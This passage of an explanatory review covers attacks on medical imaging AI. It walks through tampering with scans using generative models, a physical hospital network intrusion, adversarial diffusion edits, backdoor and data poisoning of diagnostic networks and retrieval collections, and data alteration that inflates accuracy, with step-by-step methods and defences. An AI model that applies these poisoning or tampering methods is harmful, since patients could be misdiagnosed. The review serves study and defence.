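| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The radiologists recognised 29% to 71% of the altered images before training and 27% to 70% afterwards. Their average accuracy over all images was 64% both before and after, although Zhou and colleagues thought the training showed promise. Only radiologist 3 clearly improved. Radiologist 2 caught more altered images but rejected half of the real ones, and the least experienced reader got worse. In general, experience did not predict success. The best reader had seven years of experience, and the one with 14 years recognised the fewest altered images before training.

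The radiologists spent only about 7 to 19 seconds per image in the first mixed session, but more time did not seem to help, since the two slowest readers were also the least accurate. The images had less than a third of their original pixels, so they lacked fine detail that might have exposed the changes.

Another limit is that the generators altered each mammogram separately. An examination usually includes two views of each breast, from above and at an angle, and nothing in the method makes them agree. A tumour that appears in only one view might well make a radiologist suspicious, but the readers judged single images.

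### Tampering with lung scans in a hospital

Mirsky and colleagues had already tested more of the attack's route in 2019, using three-dimensional CT scans. As part of this work, they broke into a hospital with its permission. They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network. They hid the device under a floor panel and could control it over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

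They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scanner's workstation sent the scan twice, once unencrypted and once over a connection that should have encrypted it but left the contents readable. Within ten minutes the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

To alter a scan, the team wrote CT-GAN, a program that replaces a small block of the lung and leaves the rest as it was:

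1. Choose a location. For removal this is the largest nodule, a rounded lump that may be cancer. For insertion it can be a tiny harmless nodule.
2. Cut out a block around it and rescale the block to a cube of 32 by 32 by 32 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.
3. Blank out the central 16 by 16 by 16 voxels.
4. Let the generator fill the hole to fit the surrounding tissue.
5. Return the block to its original proportions, add noise like the scan's own to hide the blur from rescaling, blend the edges and paste it back.

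The same design can insert or remove cancer because the two generators were trained on different examples. One was trained only on nodules 10 to 16 millimetres across, so it fills any hole with a large nodule. The other was trained only on benign nodules under 3 millimetres, so it fills the hole with healthy-looking tissue. The team had 169 large nodules from a public collection of 888 scans, and made more examples by flipping, shifting and rotating them. Each generator took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

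Pasting in a real tumour did not work nearly as well. The researchers automatically copied cancers from real scans into ten healthy ones and mixed these with ten genuine cancer scans. One radiologist identified all ten pasted tumours as fake but also labelled three of the genuine ones fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways, had visible borders or had noise that did not match the rest of the scan.

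### The same scans, unwarned and warned

For the reading test, Mirsky and colleagues altered scans from the public collection. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each diagnosed 80 scans, spending about ten minutes on each scan. They did not know that any had been tampered with. The team also ran a program that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition in 2017. The table shows how many scans in each group the readers diagnosed as cancer.

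| Scans | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 healthy, unaltered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 with cancer, unaltered | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 with cancer inserted | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The radiologists were almost perfect on unaltered scans, so poor reading does not explain why the altered ones fooled them. They judged that a third of the patients with inserted cancers needed immediate surgery or biopsy and that all needed follow-up. One radiologist noticed some noise where the attack had removed a nodule, but none reported anything else odd.

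Mirsky and colleagues write that the program was fooled completely, but it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans from which they had removed it. They also give the success rate for removal as 94% in the introduction and 95.8% in the results, while the counts by patient above come to 90% for the three radiologists.

In a second test, the radiologists knew about the attack and looked for it in 20 new scans. Insertions still succeeded in 60% or 70% of cases and removals in 87% or 90% (the paper gives different figures in different places). The radiologists recognised inserted cancers with 61% accuracy and removals with 39%, where guessing would give about 50%. They also suspected genuine scans of being altered. A warning seems to help more with insertions, probably because an inserted tumour can be examined, while a removal leaves ordinary-looking tissue. Twenty scans are too few to measure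 the difference precisely.

This is stronger evidence of possible harm to patients than the Pittsburgh reader test, because the radiologists read complete scans and made diagnoses. The Pittsburgh test covers more images, though, and measures more closely how well radiologists recognise tampering.

### X-rays made from a written request

Both teams had to train a network on medical images for their purpose, but anyone can now ask a general-purpose image generator for an X-ray in plain words. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on real and AI-generated X-rays, in a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026. Half of the 264 images were real, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience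 News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, lists 77 images of various parts of the body from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and 55 from RoentGen, a Stanford model built for chest X-rays.

Without knowing the purpose of the study, the radiologists first rated the quality of the 154 images in the GPT-4o set, which included real ones, and gave a diagnosis for each. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) reported that some images were AI-generated. Blum, in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, adds that 76% of the participants had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, which may explain why so few suspected it.

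Once they knew that some images were generated, the radiologists told them from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On the RoentGen set the average was 70%. Years of experience again made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better. Common giveaways were very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, symmetrical lungs and fractures that looked too clean. Of the four AI models tested, all now old, GPT-4o told its own images from real ones with 85% accuracy and GPT-5 reached 83%, while the models from Google and Meta scored below 60%.

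An X-ray generated from text, like a scan borrowed from someone else, is unlikely to match the patient's earlier images. An attacker can reduce this problem by starting from a real X-ray. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using newer image models from OpenAI and Google. The researchers took findings from 320 real reports of an enlarged heart, a pneumothorax, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. They used each model to generate X-rays showing the disease, either from text alone or by modifying a normal X-ray of another person of the same sex and similar age.

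Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the images made from text alone as synthetic, along with 34.0% of the modified X-rays and only 30.2% of those modified with OpenAI's model. They wrongly called 7.6% of the real images synthetic. The radiologists were not told that 80% of the images were generated, and they saw the supposed finding beside each image. In ordinary practice, fakes would be rare and the doctor would be looking for the disease. The researchers did not check whether the generated images showed the disease correctly.

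Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the modified X-rays that he or she had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the generated image 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's model and 84.4% for Google's. They knew that one image in each pair was generated, so guessing would have been right half the time. The real X-ray also came from a different patient, so the test gives little evidence of how well radiologists would spot a modified scan by comparing it with the same person's earlier ones.

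Some researchers build such tools for useful purposes. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) add a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while preserving the patient's anatomy, to test whether diagnostic models rely on irrelevant features. Readers found 93% of the results realistic. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) made 60,000 altered images to train a program that detects forgeries. They used ten editing models to insert or remove disease in chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. A language model wrote each instruction, an image editor carried it out, and a language model checked the result, sending it back for revision until it passed or the attempts ran out. The process needed no digital artist, but an image that passes a language model's check might not convince a radiologist.

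### Diffusion edits that leave the diagnosis alone

RoentGen and many of the newer editors are diffusion models. In training, a computer adds random noise to images, and the network learns to predict that noise so that it can be subtracted. To modify an existing picture, the program first compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers, *z*₀, and adds a limited amount of noise:

*z*ₜ = √α · *z*₀ + √(1 − α) · ε

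Here ε is random noise and α lies between 0 and 1. Most of the original survives when α is close to 1, and almost none when it is close to 0. The network then removes the noise, guided by text, so the result can differ from the original.

In August 2026, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* used this process for a white-box attack. The prompt reads "chest X-ray image of … pathology", with an artificial word in the gap. The attack adjusts the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers, until the diagnostic model gets the rebuilt X-ray wrong.

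For three models that detect several diseases at once, the AUROC fell from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. For models that detect only atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it fell from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. The only clinician who took part gave the same diagnosis for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis test and 73.8% in the test with several diseases, so, unlike with the inserted lung tumours, a doctor who checked the image could usually still correct the program. In the other 26.2% of the multi-disease images, the clinician's reading changed, and the model's new answer may have been right for the altered image.

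The paper reports that its attack was more damaging than PGD, the noise method from the 2018 experiment. However, the PGD runs in this comparison were probably weak. They lowered one atelectasis model's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, while other teams have used PGD to bring medical classifiers down to 0.00.

The researchers also tried to protect one of the multi-disease models. Its AUROC on clean images was 0.799.

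| Protection | AUROC under diffusion attack | AUROC under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.496 |
| Blurring the image | 0.458 | 0.512 |
| JPEG compression | 0.465 | 0.533 |
| Adversarial training, 50% altered images | 0.494 | 0.577 |
| Adversarial training, 75% altered images | 0.536 | 0.599 |

Adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images labeled with their original diagnoses, helped most. But it recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost to the diffusion attack, leaving an AUROC of 0.536, barely better than chance.

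The method makes sense here because the original diagnosis usually remains correct. It does not work against CT-GAN, because labelling a scan with an inserted tumour "healthy" would teach the model to ignore a plainly visible tumour. To detect that kind of tampering, a hospital has to check whether the file has changed since the scanner made it, for example with a digital signature.

### Earlier scans

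None of these reader tests gave radiologists the patient's earlier scans, which they would often have in practice. Even with those scans, a modified scan of the right patient would be harder to catch than a scan from someone else. Cancers can appear between examinations, so a new tumour could be genuine, but the disappearance of one measured last year would need an explanation.

An attacker might alter the earlier scans too. Mirsky and colleagues found that they could simulate a tumour's growth by training the generator with each nodule's diameter, but they left this out of the version they tested on radiologists. Simulated growth matters for drug trials because readers follow the same tumours from scan to scan, and an implausible sequence could attract attention. An outsider would have to find several scans and change them consistently, which would be much easier for someone who already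 holds all the images and would not need to break into a hospital.

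## Poisoned training images: chest X-ray models with a hidden trigger

An attacker who alters scans one at a time must compute noise or generate a convincing tumour for each patient. Once a model has learned a backdoor trigger, the attacker only needs to add that mark to an image.

Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, planted a backdoor of this kind in COVID-Net, an openly available network built by other researchers that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They then examined the backdoor after a second round of training.

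### Why a network learns the mark

Suppose a hospital trains a network on 10,000 chest films. An attacker adds a small white square to 100 of them and labels all 100 "healthy", although many show pneumonia. On those films the square predicts the label perfectly, unlike the signs in the lungs.

A model with one adjustable number shows how training picks this up. Let the score for disease be

*s* = *a* + *w* · *m*

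where *a* is the evidence from the lungs, *m* is 1 if the film has the square and 0 if it does not, and *w* is the weight of the square, which starts at 0. As in the single-layer model that showed how noise adds up, the probability of disease is 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). A film with clear pneumonia might have *a* = 3, which gives a probability of 95%. If the attacker has labelled it "healthy", the loss is about 3, and the slope of the loss with respect to *w* is

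∂*L*/∂*w* = (*p* − *y*) · *m* = (0.95 − 0) · 1 = 0.95

Here *p* is the probability of disease and *y* is the label, 0 for healthy. Training therefore lowers *w*. Once *w* reaches −8, the film's score is −5, the probability of disease is 0.7% and the loss is close to zero. On the 9,900 films without the square, *m* is 0, so the slope is 0 and these films don't counteract the fall in *w*. A healthy film with the square (*a* = −3) has a slope of only 0.05, so mislabelling diseased films that have the square lowers *w* much faster than adding the square to healthy ones.

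Ordinary test films have no square either, so *w* never affects the measured accuracy. A real network has to learn to detect the square, but that is easier than learning to detect pneumonia because the square looks the same on every poisoned film.

### The COVID-Net experiment

In November 2020, Matsuo and Takemoto downloaded the most accurate version of COVID-Net then available, which classified 94.3% of test images correctly, and its public collection of 13,958 training images and 300 test images. They split the collection in half between an imaginary attacker and an unsuspecting later user.

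The researchers picked 698 of the attacker's 6,978 training images at random, about 10%. On each they drew an almost white square of 5 by 5 pixels, always in the same place towards the lower right corner. The images measured 480 by 480 pixels, so the square covered about one pixel in 9,000. They labelled all the marked images with the answer the attacker wanted and trained the published network for 50 more passes through the altered set. They did this once for each of the three answers. In a fourth version, they gave each marked image a wrong label that depended on its true class, so that the trigger would cause errors without favouring one answer.

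The researchers then simulated a later user who downloads the model without knowing about the backdoor and trains it for another 20 passes on 6,980 clean images.

| Answer the attacker wanted | Success with trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Success after clean retraining | Accuracy after clean retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.3% | 88.7% | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Pneumonia | 99.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 96.0% |
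| COVID-19 | 100% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 90.7% |
| Any wrong answer | 86.7% | 91.3% | 11.3% | 86.7% |

The last two numbers in the bottom row are reversed from the paper's printed order to match its text, which puts success at about 10%.

The trigger worked almost every time, but accuracy on clean images was 3 to 16 points below that of the original model, and the backdoored models tended to mistake COVID-19 for other pneumonia. A developer who compared the new model with the published figure could have noticed the drop. Retraining removed most of this evidence. In the versions with a fixed answer, it brought accuracy back to between 90.7% and 96.0%, and the triggers still worked much of the time.

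The success rates after retraining overstate the trigger's effect because they count all 150 marked test images, 50 of which already belonged to the wanted class. A model that ignored the square would still score about 33%. A rate of 80.7% is 121 images, so the model gave the wanted answer on at least 71 of the 100 marked images from other classes. The equivalent minimums are 40 for pneumonia and 60 for COVID-19. The backdoor that produced varied errors did not survive retraining, after which the model was wrong on 11.3% of marked images and 13.3% of clean ones.

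Matsuo and Takemoto trained the models on poisoned images themselves, as a dishonest contributor to an open project or someone who republishes an altered model could. A hospital employee who can only slip X-rays into someone else's training set has less control.

### Poisoning the data without running the training

In *Explainability Matters* (2021), Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues studied an attacker who alters the training set but takes no part in training. They used a DenseNet-121 network and 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases. They drew a black square of 1 to 16 pixels on 40% of the training images and labelled those images as positive for the chosen disease and negative for the other 13.

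With a 3-by-3-pixel square as the trigger, the model assigned the chosen disease a probability of at least 60% on 99.9% of marked images that did not show the disease. Its AUROC on clean images was 0.851, compared with 0.846 for a model trained on unaltered data. The trigger also worked when its position varied from image to image, as expected of a convolutional network.

These are the best results from any stage of training, which favours the attack. By the same measure, the attack's success rate was 57% even on a model with no backdoor. The difference is clearer at a stricter threshold of 90% probability, where the rate was 27% for the clean model and 99.8% for the backdoored one.

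Nwadike and colleagues also mixed marked images into the test set to see when the backdoor would become visible in routine monitoring. AUROC was still 0.852 when one image in 1,000 carried the square and 0.847 when one in 100 did. It fell clearly, to 0.761, only at one in ten. An attacker who used the trigger sparingly would therefore barely change the overall score.

The trigger did show up in heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. In the example the researchers gave, the colour on a clean film lay over the lungs, but on the marked version it moved to the centre of the image, where the square was. They did not measure how often a radiologist would notice. Matsuo and Takemoto doubt that heat maps would stop a determined attacker, who could train the model to produce innocent-looking ones. They add that such checks have failed against triggers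 made by slightly warping the image or adding a reflection.

In a drug trial, a backdoor would be useful to someone who prepares images for reading and knows, despite the blinding, which patients are on the drug. But if the trigger is a visible square, staff at a reading centre might erase it along with any identifying marks.

### False labels and correct labels

The two chest X-ray attacks combine a mark with a false label, while label flipping changes only the labels. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the methods on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, using three simple classifiers instead of deep networks. When they gave 20% of the digits wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90% to 83%. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point.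 Backdoors on 5% to 20% of the images worked 97% to 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean digits changed by about one point at most.

If random label flipping harms a model, an ordinary accuracy test tends to reveal it, but the same test tends to miss backdoors. An attacker could make flipped labels harder to detect by relabelling only small early tumours, for example. Overall accuracy would then change much less, and a wrong label could pass for an honest disagreement.

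Poisoning can also leave every label correct. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe several such methods, which researchers have developed on everyday pictures. Translated to medicine, one of them, feature collision, might work as follows:

1. The attacker picks one patient whose tumour the model should miss.
2. The attacker takes healthy training films and adds faint noise until the network's internal description of them resembles its description of the patient's film.
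3. A radiologist checks the altered films, sees healthy lungs and confirms the label "healthy".
4. Training teaches the network that films with this internal description are healthy.
5. The network reads the patient's film, which nobody has altered, and calls it healthy.

Another method, gradient matching, works against networks trained from scratch. The attacker chooses noise that makes the poisoned images shift the network's weights in the same direction as the target patient's X-ray would if it were in the training set with the wrong label. Attackers can also build a backdoor using correctly labeled images, by adding the trigger only to those that already belong to the class they want the network to predict.

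Checking labels would probably expose many of the 698 altered COVID-Net films, since a radiologist would see pneumonia on a film marked "normal". It offers little protection when the poisoned images are correctly labeled. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those with altered content and correct labels.

### How many images an attacker needs

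In a 2026 analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), Abtahi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 poisoned images can plant a backdoor in a convolutional network for radiology or pathology, with a success rate of 70% to 95%. They argue that the attack depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the training set, so a large dataset offers no protection. If a dataset contains 250 poisoned images, they reason, three to five passes through the data expose the network to them 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean images there are.

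Most of the evidence for these figures comes from outside medicine. Abtahi and colleagues describe the conditions as laboratory benchmarks on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR, another collection of everyday pictures, along with "some medical imaging datasets". For convolutional networks, they mainly cite BadNets, an early backdoor study that, according to Matsuo and Takemoto, dealt with handwritten digits and traffic signs. For vision transformers, they give 200 to 400 images and 65% to 85% success, citing a 2018 paper that predates that design. Their claim that only the number matters relies heavily on a 2025 study of language models. They list further sources in an appendix but ran no attacks themselves.

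Their reasoning is plausible for a mark that never occurs naturally. In the one-number model above, adding another 990,000 unmarked films would not affect *w*. If the trigger were subtler and resembled something in ordinary films, the clean images would counteract it, and more of them would counteract it more strongly.

There is little direct medical evidence for the low numbers. The COVID-Net attack used 698 images, slightly above the range, but these were a tenth of the training set. Nwadike and colleagues altered tens of thousands. Neither team reduced the number to find where the attack would fail. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) calls medical backdoors an established research area and cites Feng and colleagues, who hid a trigger in the frequencies of images from three medical collections.

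In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026, first released in 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues examined attacks that keep the labels correct and aim at one chosen test image. They argue that the usual average success rate hides large differences between targets. Using gradient matching with 1% of the training images poisoned, they tried to get each of 100 plane pictures from CIFAR-10 misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked in all eight trials and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

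To predict which images would resist the attack, the researchers trained clean models from 100 random starts and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly over 40 passes of training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the plane images classified correctly most often, and 93.83% of the time on those classified correctly least often. For dog images, which are generally easy to attack, the gap widened as the attacker poisoned fewer images.

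| Poisoned training images, out of 50,000 | Success on dogs that clean models often got wrong | Success on dogs that clean models almost always got right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| 250 | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 125 | 95.0% | 58.8% |
| 50 | 66.2% | 26.3% |

If this carried over to medicine, an attacker would find it harder to hide an obvious tumour than a borderline one. It may not, since the prediction failed on a second collection, Tiny ImageNet. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of training images, 500 per class. Training images are also scarce for rare diseases, and the COVID-Net collection had 517 training images of COVID-19.

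The experiments also gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data, the network's design and the training procedure, so an outsider would probably do worse. But they do not weaken the case against backdoors, which Xu and colleagues left out because the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends mostly on the trigger and less on the image under attack.

### Poisoned prompts, image generators and reference collections

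Hospitals increasingly adapt large ready-made models, which gives an attacker more places to plant a backdoor. *BAPLe++* (2026) considers medical foundation models that developers adapt by prompt learning. These developers leave the model's weights unchanged and train a short additional input, the learned prompt, for the new task. A dishonest service provider could accept a hospital's clean, correctly labelled images and return a backdoored prompt. An attacker could also upload one to a public repository such as Hugging Face. Comparing the model's files with the originals would not reveal the backdoor, because the attacker has not changed them.

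Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a supplier's foundation model carries a backdoor into 50 to 200 institutions. They assume that the backdoor survives each institution's own training. The COVID-Net result partly supports this assumption, because three of the four backdoors survived in weakened form.

Synthetic images are another possible route for poisoning, because developers can use image generators to enlarge small training sets. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned ControlNet, an add-on that steers an image generator with a guide picture such as an outline. They trained it on 1,000 images and altered as few as ten, adding a company logo to the guide picture and substituting an explicit image for the correct result. With ten poisoned examples, the generator produced the explicit image in 64% to 98% of tests where the logo appeared. The results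 were noisy, and one version scored 98% with ten poisoned images but 74% with fifty.

Lapid and Dubin worked with faces and everyday objects. A medical equivalent might generate healthy lungs when the guide picture shows a tumour, and a developer would then train a diagnostic model on false examples. But the attacker would first have to get the trigger into the guide pictures. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports a similar obstacle for text. Less than 0.1% of the text generated by poisoned language models contained the poison, and poisoning even 40% of a model's training data would not help, because the attacker does not control the requests that produce the synthetic text. The paper also presents an attack designed to overcome this obstacle.

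Some question-answering systems look up similar cases before they reply, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They compare a new X-ray with a collection of images and reports, and pass the closest match to the model. An attacker can poison this collection without any training taking place. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did so with chest X-rays and tissue images:

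1. They sorted a sample of the collection into 40 groups of similar images.
2. For each group, they took one image and used PGD to add faint noise, until the search program's internal description of it lay close to the centre of the group. The image would then be a close match for many future patients.
3. They had a language model rewrite the accompanying report so that it was wrong but believable. It might turn "massive" into "moderate", viral pneumonia into fluid on the lungs, or an immediate CT scan into a follow-up in six months.
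4. They put the 40 altered pairs into the collection, where they made up less than 1% of the entries.

Performance fell by 8.78% on average across five models, including GPT-5. On multiple-choice questions about one set of chest X-rays, where 0 means guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 75 with no collection of cases to search and 81 with a clean one. With a poisoned collection it scored 70 or 72, depending on the search program, which was worse than not searching. On questions for which the search returned a poisoned entry, it scored 44, although those questions may also have been harder than average.

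Three simple filters, which looked for unusual images, unusual text and reports that did not match their images, barely reduced how often the poisoned entries came up. This kind of poisoning is easier to undo than a backdoor, because once someone finds the bad entry, they can delete it without retraining the model.

### Cleaning the training data

Automatic cleaning methods usually examine a network's internal representation of each training image. Activation clustering divides the images of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned. It assumes that the network represents poisoned images differently from clean ones with the same label. SPECTRE ranks the images of a class by how far they depart from the class's usual pattern and removes the most extreme. FLARE checks all of the network's layers for abnormal patterns.

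SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, starts from a few images whose status an expert has already established. In the main tests these were 22 pictures from CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. For every other training image, SAGE computes

score = Σ exp(τ · simⱼ) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · simⱼ)

Each sum runs over the verified images *j*. Here, simⱼ is the similarity between the image being scored and verified image *j*, gⱼ is 1 if image *j* is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and a larger τ gives closer matches more weight. SAGE deletes images with a score of 0.5 or more. If τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones, its score is 0.67 and SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to the clean ones is 0.7 instead, its score is 0.42 and SAGE keeps it.

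Han and colleagues tested four backdoors that leave the images' labels correct, planting each in 500 of the 50,000 training images. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after cleaning and retraining.

| Backdoor | No cleaning | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 7% |
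| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 7% |
| *Accuracy on clean images* | 95% | 93–95% | 90–95% | 90–94% | 46–55% |

FLARE suppressed all four backdoors but ruined the model. Activation clustering suppressed only one and had no effect on the other three. SAGE best balanced suppressing the backdoors with preserving the model, but it left triggers that worked 27% to 46% of the time, which is still a serious fault in a diagnostic program. These results also cast doubt on the advice of Abtahi and colleagues, who recommend spectral signatures, the older method that SPECTRE refines, as a main defence for medical imaging. They also propose running models from several suppliers side by side and investigating cases where the models disagree, but nobody has yet validated this as a way to detect poisoning.

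Cleaning worked better against attacks on a single image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and cut the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. It deleted 1.5% to 2% of the training set, and a third to a half of the deleted images were harmless. Against one version of gradient matching, a rival method called EPIC was just as effective but discarded about 20,000 images, 40% of the data.

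A hospital would have trouble meeting SAGE's conditions. SAGE needs two confirmed poisoned images, so someone must already have discovered the attack. It also needs verified clean examples from every class. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random, the number of harmless images deleted rose from around 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. Methods that rely only on clean examples don't need confirmed poisoned images, but they are fragile. Han and colleagues cite a detector that did worse than chance after a single poisoned image got into its reference set of 100.

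All these cleaning results come from small everyday pictures. In a medical collection, images of a rare disease could look like outliers, and a method that deletes outliers might remove the cases the model most needs. A single chest X-ray can also show several diseases. Nwadike and colleagues observed in 2021 that existing defences assumed one label per image and mostly failed when the attacker had poisoned more than one.

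## Altered datasets that make a weak classifier look accurate: the Yale brain imaging experiment

Someone who poisons a training set usually wants the model to make particular mistakes, but a researcher or company with a weak model may want it to look accurate. They often control every image in the study. Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost (2023), in *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, showed that this can work. They took brain data from which three kinds of model could hardly diagnose anything and altered it until all three were 99% accurate.

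The data came from 245 people whom researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles had scanned with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Of these, 117 had no diagnosis, 46 had schizophrenia, 44 had bipolar disorder and 38 had ADHD. The Yale team divided each brain into 268 regions and calculated the functional connectivity of each pair, meaning how closely the activity of the two regions rose and fell together while the person rested. This gave 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 numbers per person, which the classifiers used as input instead of the scans.

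### Moving every case to the correct side

The attack uses the same kind of calculation as the noise in the Harvard and MIT experiment, but it pushes each case towards the right answer and changes the whole dataset:

1. Divide the people into equal groups, called folds, and set one fold aside.
2. Train a model on everyone else, using the true diagnoses.
3. For each person in the fold set aside, work out which change to the 35,778 numbers would most help the model reach the true diagnosis.
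4. Move that person's numbers a short distance in that direction.
5. Set aside the next fold and repeat until everyone has been in a fold once.

For a linear model that separates two groups, the rule is

*x* ← *x* + ε · *w* for a person with the disease

*x* ← *x* − ε · *w* for a person without it

*x* is the person's list of numbers, *w* is the model's list of weights and ε sets the size of the move. The model adds up the products of *x* and *w*, and a positive total means disease. The move changes that total by ε times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the squared weights sum to 1 and a patient's total is −0.6, which the model wrongly classifies as healthy. With ε = 1, the total becomes +0.4 and the model classifies the patient correctly. If the move is spread evenly over 35,778 numbers, each changes by about 0.005.

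An outside analyst would train a new model on the altered data, so the attack has to work on models that the attacker has never seen. It does so because its changes are consistent across people. When each scan has far more numbers than the dataset has people, training can almost always find a direction that separates the diagnoses in the training set, even if the diagnoses are unrelated to the scans. Such a direction is nearly useless on new people. But in ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, so the models find nearly the same direction each time. The attack then shifts all the patients one way along it and all the healthy people the other way. This turns a coincidence in the original data into a real pattern in the altered data, which any later training is likely to find.

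### From 50% to 99%

Rosenblatt and colleagues tested three simple models: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between groups), and a small three-layer neural network. They then tried the attack on BrainNetCNN, a deeper network designed for connectivity data, and on a second dataset of 1,126 people from Philadelphia, where the task was to predict self-reported sex.

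| Data and task | Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 people, four diagnostic groups | SVM, logistic regression, small network | about 50% | 99% |
| 245 people, four diagnostic groups | BrainNetCNN | 41.10% | 79.31% |
| 1,126 people, sex | SVM | 79.40% | 100% |
| 1,126 people, sex | Logistic regression | 79.13% | 100% |
| 1,126 people, sex | Small network | 76.47% | 99.91% |

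A program that answered "no diagnosis" for all 245 people would be right 47.76% of the time, so the original models had learned almost nothing. The team measured the new accuracy as an unsuspecting recipient of the dataset would, by training new models and testing them on people left out of training. Data altered using one of the three simple models also raised the accuracy of the other two.

The altered numbers correlated with the originals at more than 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Even at 0.99, changes unrelated to the original values could vary about a seventh as much as the values themselves. The team did not test whether an expert or a program could spot the alteration.

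### Choosing which method wins

A company may care less about high accuracy than about beating a competitor. Here the first attack is no help, because it improves every model. The team therefore trained two models for each fold, the one to favour and its rival, and moved the cases by

*x* ← *x* − λ · ( *g*₁′ − η · *g*₂′ )

The gradient *g*₁ is the direction that raises the favoured model's loss fastest, and *g*₂ is the same for the rival. The attacker removes from *g*₁ the part that lies along *g*₂, which leaves *g*₁′. Suppose each person's data were only two numbers. If the favoured model improves fastest when both numbers rise equally, and the rival improves fastest when only the first rises, then raising only the second helps the favoured model without changing the rival's score.

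But retraining the rival can teach it to use the second number. The other term, *g*₂′, is the part of *g*₂ perpendicular to *g*₁. Moving along *g*₂′ makes the cases harder for the rival, and η sets how much harder. The results below all come from the 245 people and were produced without this term.

| Favoured method | Its accuracy | Rival | Rival's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 90.6% | SVM | 76.8% |
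| Small network | 77.0% | Logistic regression | 62.3% |
| BrainNetCNN | 85.43% | Small network | 52.33% |
| Small network | 99.27% | BrainNetCNN | 80.16% |

On the original data, the small network was no better than the SVM or logistic regression. The largest gap the team created between them was 17 points. The team could also make BrainNetCNN beat the small network by 33 points or lose to it by 19. In most of these comparisons the losing method improved too, which would make the result look more like an ordinary comparison of a good method and a better one.

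### Why shared data and code do not expose the change

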